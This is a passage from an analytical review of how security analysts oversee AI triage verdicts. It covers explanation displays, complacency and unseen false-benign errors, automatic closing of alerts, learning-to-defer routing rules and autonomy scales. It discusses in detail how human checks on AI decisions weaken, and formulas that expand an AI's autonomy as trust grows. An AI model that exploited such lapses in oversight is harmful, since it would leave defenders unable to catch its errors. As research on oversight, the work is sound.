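| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
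| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgment | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

People worked fastest with the rationale, and Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. The counterfactual took the most time and effort, partly because people could move sliders to see how the recommendation would change. Accuracy was significantly higher with the counterfactual and the hybrid than with the other two displays, but it didn't differ significantly between the counterfactual and the hybrid.

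These results can't show that explanations help, because nobody judged alerts without an explanation. The number of tasks was also small. Participants made 96 judgments with each display, so the gap between the confidence and rationale displays is about six judgments.

More seriously, Rajhans, like the Cloud Security Alliance's study, doesn't report how many of the AI's recommendations were wrong. If none were, the hybrid display's higher accuracy would show only that it persuaded people to follow the AI more often. The share of changed judgments is ambiguous too, since people can change from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

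Rajhans calls the table's "trust score" row "trust calibration", but the score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so it doesn't show whether that trust matched the tool's accuracy. Rajhans, a manager at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes her guidelines as preliminary because the sample was small, which seems right.

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24. Analysts preferred explanations with short summaries, indicators such as a known malicious domain, and clear next steps. During triage, many ignored charts showing how much each feature had contributed to a score. They also wanted local context that current tools often lack, such as whether a user had ever opened a given resource at that hour.

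Most worryingly, participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst reasoned that extra information would save time even if it was right 60% of the time, and that people would learn to recognise when it was wrong. That tradeoff may be reasonable for false-malicious verdicts that somebody investigates anyway, but it's a poor one for false-benign verdicts, which analysts rarely discover.

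An example in the paper unintentionally shows that an explanation can seem well supported when it isn't. The example has three log lines: a failed login for "admin", a successful switch from "admin" to "root", the account with full control of the system, and an outgoing network connection. The paper's model explanation describes these as brute-force access, escalation and potential data theft, and matches them to a technique in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. But one failed login isn't a brute-force attack, and none of the lines records any data leaving. The ATT&CK entry is for the Windows command shell, while the logs come from a Unix-type system. The activity may well be malicious, and the lines may be only an excerpt, but an analyst who read only the explanation would misunderstand what the logs established.

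Rastogi and colleagues also propose a curve on which trust rises with moderate explanation and falls with too much. They drew it by coding interview statements, so it describes what analysts said and doesn't predict how often they would accept a wrong verdict. A box in the paper lists better results for their proposed display, including 3.3 minutes per alert instead of 4.1, but gives no sample size, so these results deserve little weight.

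Explanations also take time to read. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes 32 interviews with security professionals. AI tools could reduce the number of alerts they handled, but gave them more explanations, scores and evidence trails to interpret.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Another option is to withhold the verdict. An approach called evaluative AI presents the evidence for and against each possibility and leaves the conclusion to the person. An analyst using it has no recommendation to approve, so rubber-stamping should be harder.

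*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) used this format in a study of network alerts. The assistant, also called ContextBuddy, learns which kinds of information were useful in past investigations and selects them for a new alert. For each type of attack, the screen showed which traffic features counted for and against it. It also showed typical values from past traffic so that people could question the AI's evidence.

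The 13 participants weren't SOC analysts, and only one had used an intrusion detection system. Each classified four alerts with all the available features, four with only the features that ContextBuddy selected, and four in a version that let them add features back. Accuracy was 86.5% with only the selected features and 65.4% in each of the other two conditions. With the selected features, people also took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187.

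The improvement from 65.4% to 86.5% is 11 more correct answers out of 52. Seven of those 11 came from a single type of alert, which the AI tended to confuse with another class. Nobody classified that type correctly when shown all the features, but seven people did when shown the selected ones. The version that let people add features was always tested last, so tiredness may explain some of its poor result.

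This study provides little evidence about the for-and-against format itself. People in the baseline condition rated how much they had used the explanations, so they apparently saw the same kind, and the comparison tests the selection of features. The study also had no condition in which the AI recommended an answer. A screen that adds up the evidence for each type of attack may still reveal which type the AI considers most likely, and so implicitly recommend an answer.

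*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared one-sided explanations with ones that argued both for and against a claim. People who saw either kind were less confident than people who saw retrieved passages, both when their judgments were correct and when they were wrong. Average confidence in wrong judgments still stayed above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Arguments on both sides may therefore make people more cautious without helping them recognize when caution is needed.

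A for-and-against display could also mislead analysts because attacks are rare. Two columns of similar length could suggest that an attack is about as likely as not, when the real chance is about 0.01% for an alert that the AI would call benign. Analysts might then escalate far too many harmless alerts, so the display would probably need to show the base rate as well.

### What makes an explanation checkable

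The most direct improvement is to link each factual sentence to the exact log line, header or query result that supports it. The rationale for the invoice email would then show the link's real address beside the words "document portal", so the analyst could see the mismatch in seconds. Linking to a whole log file would be much less useful because the analyst would still have to find the line. The physicians' results also suggest that the analyst should check both whether the evidence exists and whether it would look any different in an attack.

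Links can't show evidence that the agent never retrieved, so the explanation should also state what the agent didn't check or couldn't access. For the invoice email, it might include "The agent did not open the link" or "The sign-in logs for this account were unavailable". Ordinary software can compile much of this from the agent's query record by listing queries that failed, returned nothing or never ran. That list doesn't depend on the language model's account of its own work, and it shows the analyst where to look next.

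The explanation should also name evidence that would reverse the verdict. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, considers counterfactuals particularly suitable for SOCs because they suggest what to investigate. But many counterfactuals describe only the model's behavior. For example, "This email would have been flagged if the sender were unknown" is true of the invoice email but doesn't tell the analyst what to check. A more useful explanation would be "The verdict is wrong if the linked page asks for a password on a domain that the supplier doesn't own." An analyst who checked the page would find that the verdict on this email is wrong.

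## How trust changes with months of use

An analyst who opens the page behind the invoice email learns that the email was phishing and that the AI can be wrong about similar messages, while an analyst who accepts the AI's verdict learns neither. Over months, such differences could affect how much each analyst trusts the tool. No published study appears to have measured whether the same SOC analysts accept more wrong verdicts over time, so the evidence comes from short laboratory experiments, one company's usage logs and interviews.

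### Learning only from visible errors

Analysts in a SOC usually learn about false alarms but not about missed attacks. A missed attack may surface later through another alert or a call from the authorities, as happened at Target. But the analyst who closed the original alert learns of the miss only if somebody traces the attack back to that alert and tells them.

Analysts' own mistakes further distort their view of the tool. An analyst whose distrust leads them to dismiss a correct "malicious" verdict will remember it as another false alarm and trust the tool even less.

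Suppose an analyst working through the example queue has accepted 1,000 benign verdicts and never heard of an error. Trusting the next one is reasonable because attacks are so rare, but the clean record gives the analyst very little information about how many attacks the AI misses:

| Attacks the AI catches | Chance of no known error in 1,000 benign verdicts, if every miss comes to light | The same chance, if misses never come to light |
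|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 59% | 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 35% | 100% |

Even with perfect feedback, an AI that catches nine attacks in ten is only about 2.6 times as likely to produce a clean run of 1,000 verdicts as one that catches none. The analyst would need about 2,850 benign verdicts in a row, all confirmed correct, before an AI that catches nothing had less than a 5% chance of producing such a run. Without feedback, the analyst can't tell the three AIs apart after any number of verdicts, because all three produce the same clean record.

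Analysts can create their own feedback by rechecking benign verdicts, but they are likely to recheck fewer as they come to trust them. Suppose an analyst receives 100 benign verdicts a day, about one in 9,500 is wrong, and a thorough check always reveals a missed attack. An analyst who checks one verdict in five would find an error about once every 475 working days. If the analyst responds to that long wait by checking only one in twenty, the average wait becomes about 1,900 working days, or more than seven years.

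The same analyst would be slow to notice if the tool got worse. If an update raised the AI's miss rate from one attack in ten to five in ten, an analyst checking one verdict in twenty would still take an average of 380 working days to find the first miss. Unless audits reveal the misses, trust can stay the same while the tool catches far fewer attacks.

### Complacency after twenty minutes

In the laboratory, people monitor automation less well when its reliability never changes. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions and missed some. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten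 minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught these failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This fits the account of complacency in which other work competes with checking for attention.

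A technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, apparently describes the first of these experiments in more detail. Its 24 participants watched four gauges, with 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The constant system caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 throughout, while the variable system alternated between those two levels. After the first 40 minutes, people with the variable system were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, but detection remained low among those with the constant system.

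Average reliability was about 72% in both groups, so the difference came from how steady the automation was. Surprisingly, people in the constant group did no better when the system left them seven malfunctions per block than when it left them two. But that comparison probably had only six people on each side and could easily have missed a real difference.

Parasuraman and Bahri's team had predicted the main result, reasoning that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and that each similar encounter reinforces this view. The feedback may also have contributed. The needle jumped back to the centre of the gauge when a participant caught a malfunction, but the program corrected any missed fault after ten seconds, so participants had little to show them what they had missed.

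For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant group then caught more malfunctions but never reached the variable group's level. Part of the improvement may have come from having all 16 malfunctions to find, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common. So an obvious failure can restore some of the lost vigilance, but this experiment doesn't show that it restores all of it.

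Benign verdicts in the example queue are an extreme version of the constant condition, because only one in 9,491 is wrong and an analyst would see no change from week to week. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also be a problem with automation that is 99–100% reliable, although the experiment didn't test reliability above 87.5%. The participants weren't security analysts, and two hours of simulated flight can't show whether complacency deepens over a year or levels off after the first day.

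### Ten months of questions to a language model

The longest record of analysts using a language model comes from the security company eSentire. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered, and eSentire helped fund the study.

About 4% of the queries, or roughly 120, asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. By comparison, 31% asked for help with commands, often to find out what one did, and 22% asked for help with writing and editing text. Of the 950 queries about commands, about 3% asked for a verdict, and these came from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decisions themselves. They propose that tools show evidence first and leave out labels such as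 "malicious".

The logs support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to. Analysts had good reason not to ask GPT-4 for verdicts, because it had no access to eSentire's internal systems and company rules barred them from sending it confidential data. They could also get a judgment without asking for one, because GPT-4's explanations of commands often included the likely intent and pointed out suspicious behaviour.

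More importantly, these analysts chose when to consult the model. In AI-assisted triage, the verdict appears with the alert whether or not the analyst asks for it. An analyst who would never ask the model whether an alert is malicious might still accept a verdict already on the screen.

Together, the analysts sent the model fewer than 10 queries a day in the first few months and more than 30 a day in January and February 2024, while the number of monthly users rose from 4 to a peak of 25. But one person sent about 600 of the queries, and Singh and colleagues classed 34 of the 45 analysts as low users. Analysts averaged fewer than two queries a week overall, so the logs don't show how heavy daily use affects most people.

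Singh and colleagues give a few examples of what happens after a visible error. Thirteen analysts stopped using the model within one or two months, and nine of them had shown no sign of frustration. One of the others left after two wrong answers in a row, and another after the model refused a request. But two analysts who encountered apparent errors kept using the model for at least four months. The researchers didn't interview anyone about why they stopped, so other reasons are quite possible.

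Analysts may use a tool more without trusting it more. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may explain some of the rise in use, and they didn't measure trust or whether the model's answers were right. Deploying a tool also doesn't guarantee that analysts will use it. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which analysts made little use of an explainable AI tool, and the tool didn't improve their accuracy.

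Analysts may learn to trust a model on tasks that are easy to check, then apply that trust to its verdicts. If a model rewrites a paragraph badly, the analyst can usually see the problem at once. Errors in a summary are harder to spot because they can be omissions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by language models often left out critical details. A false-benign verdict is even harder to spot, so months of good experience with editing would be poor evidence for trusting a model's benign verdicts.

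### What practitioners have seen and what they fear

Security staff worry about relying too much on language models. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts and nine were engineers. The rest were managers, security chiefs and red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. German public funders and the company nicos AG supported the work.

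Participants rated five risks of using language models in a SOC, including hallucinations and data leaks. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. The researchers chose the five risks, so the ratings don't show whether participants would have thought of over-reliance first.

From the interviews, Thurner and colleagues identified seven human factors that contribute to over-reliance. The experiments in earlier sections and the flight simulations support some of them better than others:

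| Factor | Practitioners' explanation | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust suggestions more than senior staff do | Mixed: beginners had the higher detection rate in Microsoft's trial |
| Familiarization | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently | No measurements over months of SOC work |
| Normalization | Growing trust slowly turns into uncritical acceptance | Monitoring suffers within 20 minutes in simulators, but the longer trend is unknown |
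| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut for busy analysts | Fairly good: extra tasks reduce monitoring and checking |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired people have less capacity for critical thought | Little that involves AI verdicts |
| Presentation | A coherent explanation can persuade even when it is wrong | Fairly good: explanations often increase acceptance |
| Identification | Sharing a decision with an AI makes people feel less accountable | Some: students who off-loaded responsibility followed more wrong instructions |

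Familiarization and normalization are the two factors that depend most on long use, and they have the least evidence behind them.

Thurner and colleagues separated what participants had experienced from what they expected. They labelled a claim "experience-based" only if the participant had seen it happen in actual use, and asked a follow-up question when this wasn't clear. They labelled all other claims "envisioned".

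A few practitioners in the interviews admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. But interviewees described the best-known kind of decline, in which review gradually lapses, only as something that might happen. A SOC manager raised the plausible fear that people who come to trust a model in daily life will skip one review at work because it's easier, and keep skipping until the model makes more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

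In most of the wrong verdicts participants had seen, the model had labeled harmless activity as malicious. The same manager's model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft because they involved large encrypted transfers and the model lacked the context that these were routine. In phishing detection, participants had seen models flag messages for broken English or foreign-language patterns.

People's main fear, by contrast, was missed attacks. One security chief summed up the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Thurner and colleagues describe no real attack that got through because an analyst had accepted a model's verdict. There may have been none at these organisations, or some that nobody traced to a verdict. Interviews can't show which, because participants can only report the errors they know about.

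A majority thought that language models should lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This would catch more attacks, but it could also bring back false alarms, and overloaded analysts might start ignoring correct alarms too.

One engineer argued that over-reliance wouldn't matter if models never made errors. That is true, but a very good model still makes a few, and the people who have to catch them have had almost no practice at finding them.

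Participants also thought model drift, a gradual decline in performance, was manageable. This seems optimistic if they expect to notice it in everyday work, since analysts are least likely to see the errors that matter most.

These interviews can't show that anyone's trust changed, because each person took part only once. Participants may also have understated how often they skip checks, as Thurner and colleagues acknowledge. The volunteers worked mostly in Western Europe and were probably more interested in language models than most SOC staff.

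### Keeping the skill to disagree

Doubting an AI's verdict helps only if the analyst can work out the right answer. Experienced analysts might lose that skill without practice, and new ones might never learn it. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that SOCs could end up with a generation of analysts who can't work without language models, though this too was a harm the analyst envisioned rather than observed.

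Infosecurity Magazine reports that 92% of respondents to a 2026 survey by the security vendor Swimlane were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. The survey covered 500 security professionals and leaders in the US and UK, all at organisations using AI.

That confidence in spotting bad recommendations is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's trial, in which analysts accepted 46% of the AI's verdicts that wrongly called an email benign. Most of the control group caught the same emails without help, so many analysts probably had the skill but didn't use it after seeing the AI's verdict. Asking analysts whether they could spot a bad recommendation measures whether they believe they can, but a SOC also needs to know how often they use that skill.

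In the same survey, 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills, while 88% said it had improved their job satisfaction. Satisfaction was virtually the same among people who thought AI was helping their skills and those who thought the opposite. A manager who relied on staff satisfaction to detect skill loss would therefore probably miss it. Swimlane sells security automation, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the complaint about skills, but the figure is still self-reported.

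New analysts may be more vulnerable than experienced ones. Swimlane's chief executive pointed out that analysts learn the fundamentals partly through routine work, much of which AI is taking over. Forty-seven percent of respondents expected AI to make the profession harder to enter, mostly because employers would demand more of beginners.

Reviewing only flagged alerts could, however, teach beginners what attacks look like much faster. They would meet one attack in about 57 alerts, compared with one in every 1,000 if they worked through the example queue by hand. But they would see only the attacks that the AI already catches, usually with its answer attached, and would learn little about the ones it misses. Some of Thurner and colleagues' participants thought that only experts could reliably spot errors in a model's output, although others considered these tools most useful for junior staff.

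The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues includes a separate experiment on returning to manual work. Another 24 young adults did the three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, one task ran automatically for 18 of them, while the other six did something unrelated. Everyone then went back to doing all three by hand, and repeated the cycle four times. The researchers found no sustained loss of performance after the automated periods.

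That result is mildly reassuring about short breaks from a task, but Parasuraman and colleagues left open whether longer periods of automation would be harmful. An analyst who has spent a year reading an agent's reports may be out of practice in ways that ten minutes can't reveal. For example, they may no longer know which log to search when the first query returns nothing.

To detect a loss of unaided skill, a SOC would have to test the same analysts without AI on comparable cases, once before the tool arrives and again after several months. It would also need to test similar analysts who hadn't used the tool, because people improve with experience. Without that comparison, an analyst whose unaided score stayed at 80% for a year might look unaffected even if colleagues working without the tool had risen to 90%.

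## Deciding which verdicts a person reviews

Analysts can correct a wrong verdict only if the SOC sends it to them. Reviewing benign verdicts catches a useful number of extra attacks for little effort when attacks are common, as in Microsoft's phishing trial. In the example queue, attacks are so rare that the same review takes hundreds of hours to find at most one.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the analyst sees | Wrong verdicts the analyst can still catch |
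|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Every alert, with the AI's verdict | Both kinds |
| Automatic closing | Only alerts that the AI calls malicious | False-malicious verdicts |
| Review of uncertain cases | Only alerts on which the AI has low confidence | Both kinds, unless the AI was confident |
| Automatic action with later supervision | A record of what the AI has already done | Both kinds, but only after the harm may have begun |

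Reviewing the AI's verdicts afterward is more useful for errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the AI wrongly blocks a customer's account, the customer will probably complain within hours, and an analyst can unblock it. If the AI wrongly closes an alert about an intruder, nobody complains, and the intruder keeps working until someone reads the record.

Many SOCs will mix these arrangements, for example by closing confident benign verdicts automatically and sending everything else to people.

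### Microsoft's case for automatic closing

When Bono tested Microsoft's phishing agent, it already closed the emails it judged harmless. He calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol and uses his trial to defend it. Analysts who saw the agent's benign verdicts were much more likely than the control group to call those emails harmless, whether the verdict was right or wrong. He concludes that showing analysts these emails brings little benefit and takes a lot of their time.

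In the trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts judged all 25 emails. Bono calculated how they would have done if the agent had closed the 20 it called benign.

The same figures show how much recall is lost through automatic closing. Recall is the share of all attacks that the agent and the analyst catch between them. In the trial, the agent flagged 80% of attacks. Analysts confirmed 88% of those and caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had called benign.

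Recall with automatic closing = 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70

Recall with full review = (0.80 × 0.88) + (0.20 × 0.54) = 0.81

Full review therefore catches about 11 more attacks in every 100, but analysts have to read five times as many emails. If the trial's published times are in minutes, reviewing the 20 extra emails takes 36 minutes and catches an average of 0.54 more attacks, or one for every 67 minutes of work. Each additional attack caught also comes with about five extra false alarms. Many organisations would accept the extra work and false alarms to stop a phishing attack.

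Bono's headline measure can't be used to assess this trade-off. He reports that the agent let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, but that rate excludes the attacks they miss. A SOC could raise it further by closing everything except the few most obvious phishing emails.

Bono does report recall separately. With an agent that catches 80% of attacks, recall was 0.70 under automatic closing and 0.79 in the control group. After adjusting for analysts' experience, he estimated a loss of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. He takes this to suggest that the agent raised productivity without reducing protection. But the rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 8. Bono had set out to find whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points either side of manual work, and the trial was too small to determine that.

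The case for automatic closing is stronger if the agent rarely misses an attack. The agent caught all 11 attacks in Microsoft's sample of 93 emails, and with an agent that good, recall under automatic closing would be 0.88. But an agent that catches 80% of attacks would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time, and Bono says 80% is close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples.

Analysts also agree with benign verdicts partly because they see them, since the control group caught 83% of the same disguised attacks. The trial shows that this way of reviewing benign verdicts is less useful than it could be, which is a weaker argument for abolishing the review.

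### The same choice when attacks are rare

In the example queue, the AI labels 9,491 alerts benign, and one of them is an attack. An analyst who spends five minutes on each would need about 790 hours, or nearly 20 weeks of full-time work, to review them all, and would find at most one attack. The 509 flagged alerts would take about 42 hours to review and contain nine attacks.

Reviewers might spend the 790 hours and still miss the attack. If they caught 54% of false-benign verdicts, as in the trial, they would spend an average of about 1,465 hours per attack caught. If they also wrongly flagged 14% of harmless alerts, as in the trial, they would raise about 1,330 false alarms.

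The rule for when a check is worthwhile, from the maze experiments, needs one more term here, because a reviewer may look at a wrong verdict and accept it. If *q* is the share of benign verdicts that are wrong, *s* the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one, *V* the value of catching it and *t* the time a review takes, then reviewing benign verdicts is worthwhile when

*q* × *s* × *V* > *t*

The table gives the smallest *V*, in hours of an analyst's time, that justifies the review. It holds *s* at 54% and does not account for extra false alarms.

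| Queue | Benign verdicts that are wrong | Time per review | Catching an attack must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's trial | 1 in 20 | 1.8 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| Example queue | 1 in 9,491 | 5 minutes | 1,465 hours |
| Example queue, faster reviews | 1 in 9,491 | 30 seconds | 146 hours |
| Example queue, ten times as many attacks | 1 in 941 | 5 minutes | 145 hours |
| Example queue, AI catches only half the attacks | 1 in 1,899 | 5 minutes | 293 hours |

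A tenfold change in prevalence matters about as much as a tenfold change in review time, although a 30-second review would probably catch fewer errors than a five-minute one.

A serious breach can cost far more than 1,465 hours of analysts' work, so the formula doesn't rule out full review even in the example queue. The stronger objection to full review is that analysts could put those hours to better use by investigating the flagged alerts or looking for attacks that raise no alert.

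### Automatic closing in a working SOC

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that the security vendor Sophos uses to close alerts in the SOC that monitors its customers' networks. Two of the paper's three authors work for Sophos. The system learns from analysts' decisions. For each new alert, it looks up how often analysts have recently investigated alerts of the same type or about the same user or machine. It then estimates the chance that an analyst would investigate the new alert, and closes the alert if that chance is below a cut-off.

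Over six months, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. To measure the system's mistakes, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, chosen to include every type of alert. The false negative rate was 1.36%, which Turcotte and colleagues equate to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week.

That rate normally means a share of the alerts that needed investigating. If it is instead a share of the closed alerts, it comes to almost 26,000 alerts in six months. Either way, most of the mistakes did little harm. In all but two cases, the same attack raised other alerts that the system handled correctly. (That can cover only the mistakes that somebody found.)

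Phishing is different because a single email may be the only warning a SOC gets, so automatic closing is riskier there at the same error rate.

The Sophos figures also measure the system against the judgement of analysts, whose decisions it learned to predict. If analysts habitually dismiss some kind of real attack, the system will learn to close those alerts, and the analysts who review the sample may well find no errors. The system missed two attacks entirely, and both came from alerts that analysts had labelled wrongly.

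Attackers might try to exploit this, but Turcotte and colleagues consider the risk low because an attacker would have to keep producing harmless-looking alerts until analysts labelled them benign. That seems right for an outsider, but an intruder who takes over an administrator's account may inherit a history of alerts already labelled benign.

### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

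The simplest way to review only uncertain cases is a fixed cut-off, such as sending analysts every verdict below 80% confidence. The weakness is that analysts may do no better than the AI on those cases. Learning to defer is a family of methods that also estimate how often people are right. The basic rule is:

send the case to a person if P(person is right) > P(AI is right)

If the AI is 85% confident in its verdict on a suspicious login, and analysts judge such logins correctly 95% of the time, the rule sends the login to an analyst. A cut-off of 80% would leave it to the AI. If the AI is only 60% confident in its verdict on an obscure piece of malware, but analysts are right about such cases 55% of the time, the rule leaves the malware to the AI.

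The rule needs calibrated confidence from the AI and a record of how accurate analysts are on each kind of alert. Few SOCs get enough feedback to build such a record.

The basic rule also treats all errors as equally bad, so it fails badly when attacks are rare. Suppose the AI correctly gives every flagged alert in the example queue a 1.8% chance of being an attack. Calling each one harmless would then be right 98.2% of the time. Few analysts are that accurate, so under the rule, the AI would close all 509 flagged alerts, along with the other 9,491, and miss every attack.

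Weighting errors by the harm they do fixes this. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, closing one of the flagged alerts has an expected harm of 1.8 false alarms, compared with about 0.98 for escalating it without a review. An analyst who catches 90% of attacks and wrongly escalates 10% of harmless alerts reduces the expected harm to about 0.28. Deferring to the analyst is therefore worthwhile if the effort of reviewing the alert is equivalent to less than about 0.7 of a false alarm.

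Analysts also need enough time to review the cases they receive. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) uses fraud alerts to study a deferral rule that accounts for both error costs and limited capacity. There, a first model screens everything and people judge only some of the cases it flags, so deferral cannot catch fraud that the first model misses.

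### What a deferral rule has to know

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a deferral rule of this kind makes the best possible assignments only if it can distinguish cases where the person is better from cases where the AI is. This is difficult because the more expert the analyst is, the finer the distinctions the rule has to draw. A rule that captured all of an analyst's expertise might make the analyst unnecessary.

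When analysts have information that the system lacks, no rule can fully meet the condition. Suppose the AI is right about 85% of a certain kind of login alert. Analysts know about the user's travel plans for half of these alerts. They are right about 99% of that half and 60% of the rest. Their average is 79.5%, so a rule that can't take into account what they know will never send them one of these alerts, and accuracy will stay at 85%. If the rule could take it into account, it would send them the half where they know the travel plans, and accuracy would reach 92%.

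This is a serious limitation, because local knowledge is one of the main reasons to involve analysts. It might help to let analysts claim alerts they recognise instead of leaving every assignment to the software, but they would first need to see what the AI was about to close. The proof can't show how much accuracy a real SOC would lose.

The closest thing to a test on security alerts is a simulation in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025). It covered 12 weeks of work at about 400 alerts an hour, using two public datasets of network attacks. Four classifiers each gave every alert a priority. A fixed rule accepted a priority if at least three classifiers agreed on it, and otherwise sent the alert to the analyst. An adaptive rule learned from the analyst's corrections which alerts to send.

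| Critical alerts given the right priority | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 84% | 62% |
| Fixed rule | 86% | 60% |
| Adaptive rule | 98% | 100% |

The 100% is misleading because it covers only the 63% of critical alerts in the second dataset that the adaptive rule processed in the analyst's limited time. The rest kept the priority the classifiers had given them. Including them lowers the figure to about 86%, which is still much better than the fixed rule's.

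The fixed rule barely helped on either dataset, presumably because the classifiers often agreed on the wrong priority. A SOC that reviews only uncertain cases likewise does not review confident mistakes, such as the wrong high-confidence benign verdicts at CrowdStrike.

The simulation used the dataset's answer key in place of a human analyst, so its results don't account for errors caused by fatigue or deference to the AI. This omission matters more because the system stores each of the analyst's decisions and applies it to matching alerts without further review. A real analyst who approved one wrong priority could therefore cause the same error many times.

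### Asset value, reversibility and novelty

Other routing rules send an alert to a person when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, or when the AI has processed little activity of that kind. These rules don't estimate whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.

For example, a SOC could have people review every alert about a domain controller, the server that manages logins for a whole network, and let the AI close the alerts it calls benign on ordinary machines. Suppose catching an attack is worth 5,000 hours on a domain controller and 500 on an ordinary computer. In the example queue, where the threshold is 1,465 hours, only the benign verdicts about domain controllers are worth reviewing. If those make up 1% of the total, the review takes about eight hours instead of 790. (This assumes that attacks are equally common on both kinds of machine.)

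Attackers often begin on unimportant machines. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at a simulated port in which the attackers sent a phishing email to office staff and moved from there to an engineering workstation. A rule based only on the value of the first machine would have given that attack a low priority when it was easiest to stop.

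Reversibility matters most for actions such as cutting a computer off from the network. In one example from Mohsin and colleagues, software automatically starts isolating infected machines but waits for an analyst's approval before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account. A wrongly closed alert can be harder to put right than a wrongly isolated laptop. Anyone can reopen the alert, but in practice nobody does so without a reason to suspect it.

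Novelty is harder to use, because the AI may not detect that a case is new. Jalalvand and colleagues point out that models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. Simple records of past alerts are probably safer to rely on than the model's own uncertainty estimates. The Sophos system, for example, records how long ago each type of alert last appeared at a given customer, and a SOC could send a type's first alert to a person whatever the verdict. Attackers who imitate routine activity would still get past this rule.

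These rules are sensible, but no experiment appears to have measured whether analysts catch more attacks with them than without.

### Levels of autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Handle every alert by hand |
| 1 | Scores alerts and recommends actions | Make every decision |
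| 2 | Runs routine detection and proposes responses | Approve critical actions |
| 3 | Carries out defined tasks, such as removing phishing emails | Supervise, and step in on uncertain or novel cases |
| 4 | Runs most operations, including recovery from attacks | Audit the results and set policy |

A single level can't always describe a tool well. Microsoft's agent acts alone when it classifies an email as benign but only advises when it classifies one as malicious. It therefore works at about level 1 for malicious verdicts and about level 3 for benign verdicts, which can hide an attack if they are wrong.

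The paper also offers a formula for how much autonomy, *A*, to allow:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

*C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the level of trust, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. An awkward consequence of the formula is that with full trust (*T* = 1), *A* is 1 however risky the task is. Even when complexity and risk are both 1, weights of 0.5 and a trust of 0.8 give an *A* of 0.8, which is level 3.

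Trust in turn rises with the AI's explainability and past performance. But explanations can make people accept wrong answers, and a clean record on benign verdicts shows very little when attacks are rare. A SOC that followed the formula could give an AI more freedom without good evidence that it catches attacks.

Defenders in the port exercises tried part of this scheme with CyberAlly, an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. They checked everything it produced at first and gave it more freedom as they came to trust it. Mohsin and colleagues report that response time fell from 8 hours to 90 minutes and false positives fell from 70% to 35%.

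The case study describes no control group, so practice could explain some of the improvement. It also doesn't report how many of the assistant's wrong verdicts the defenders accepted. Mohsin and colleagues present the growth in trust as a success, and perhaps it was, but it would have looked much the same if the analysts were gradually checking less than they should.

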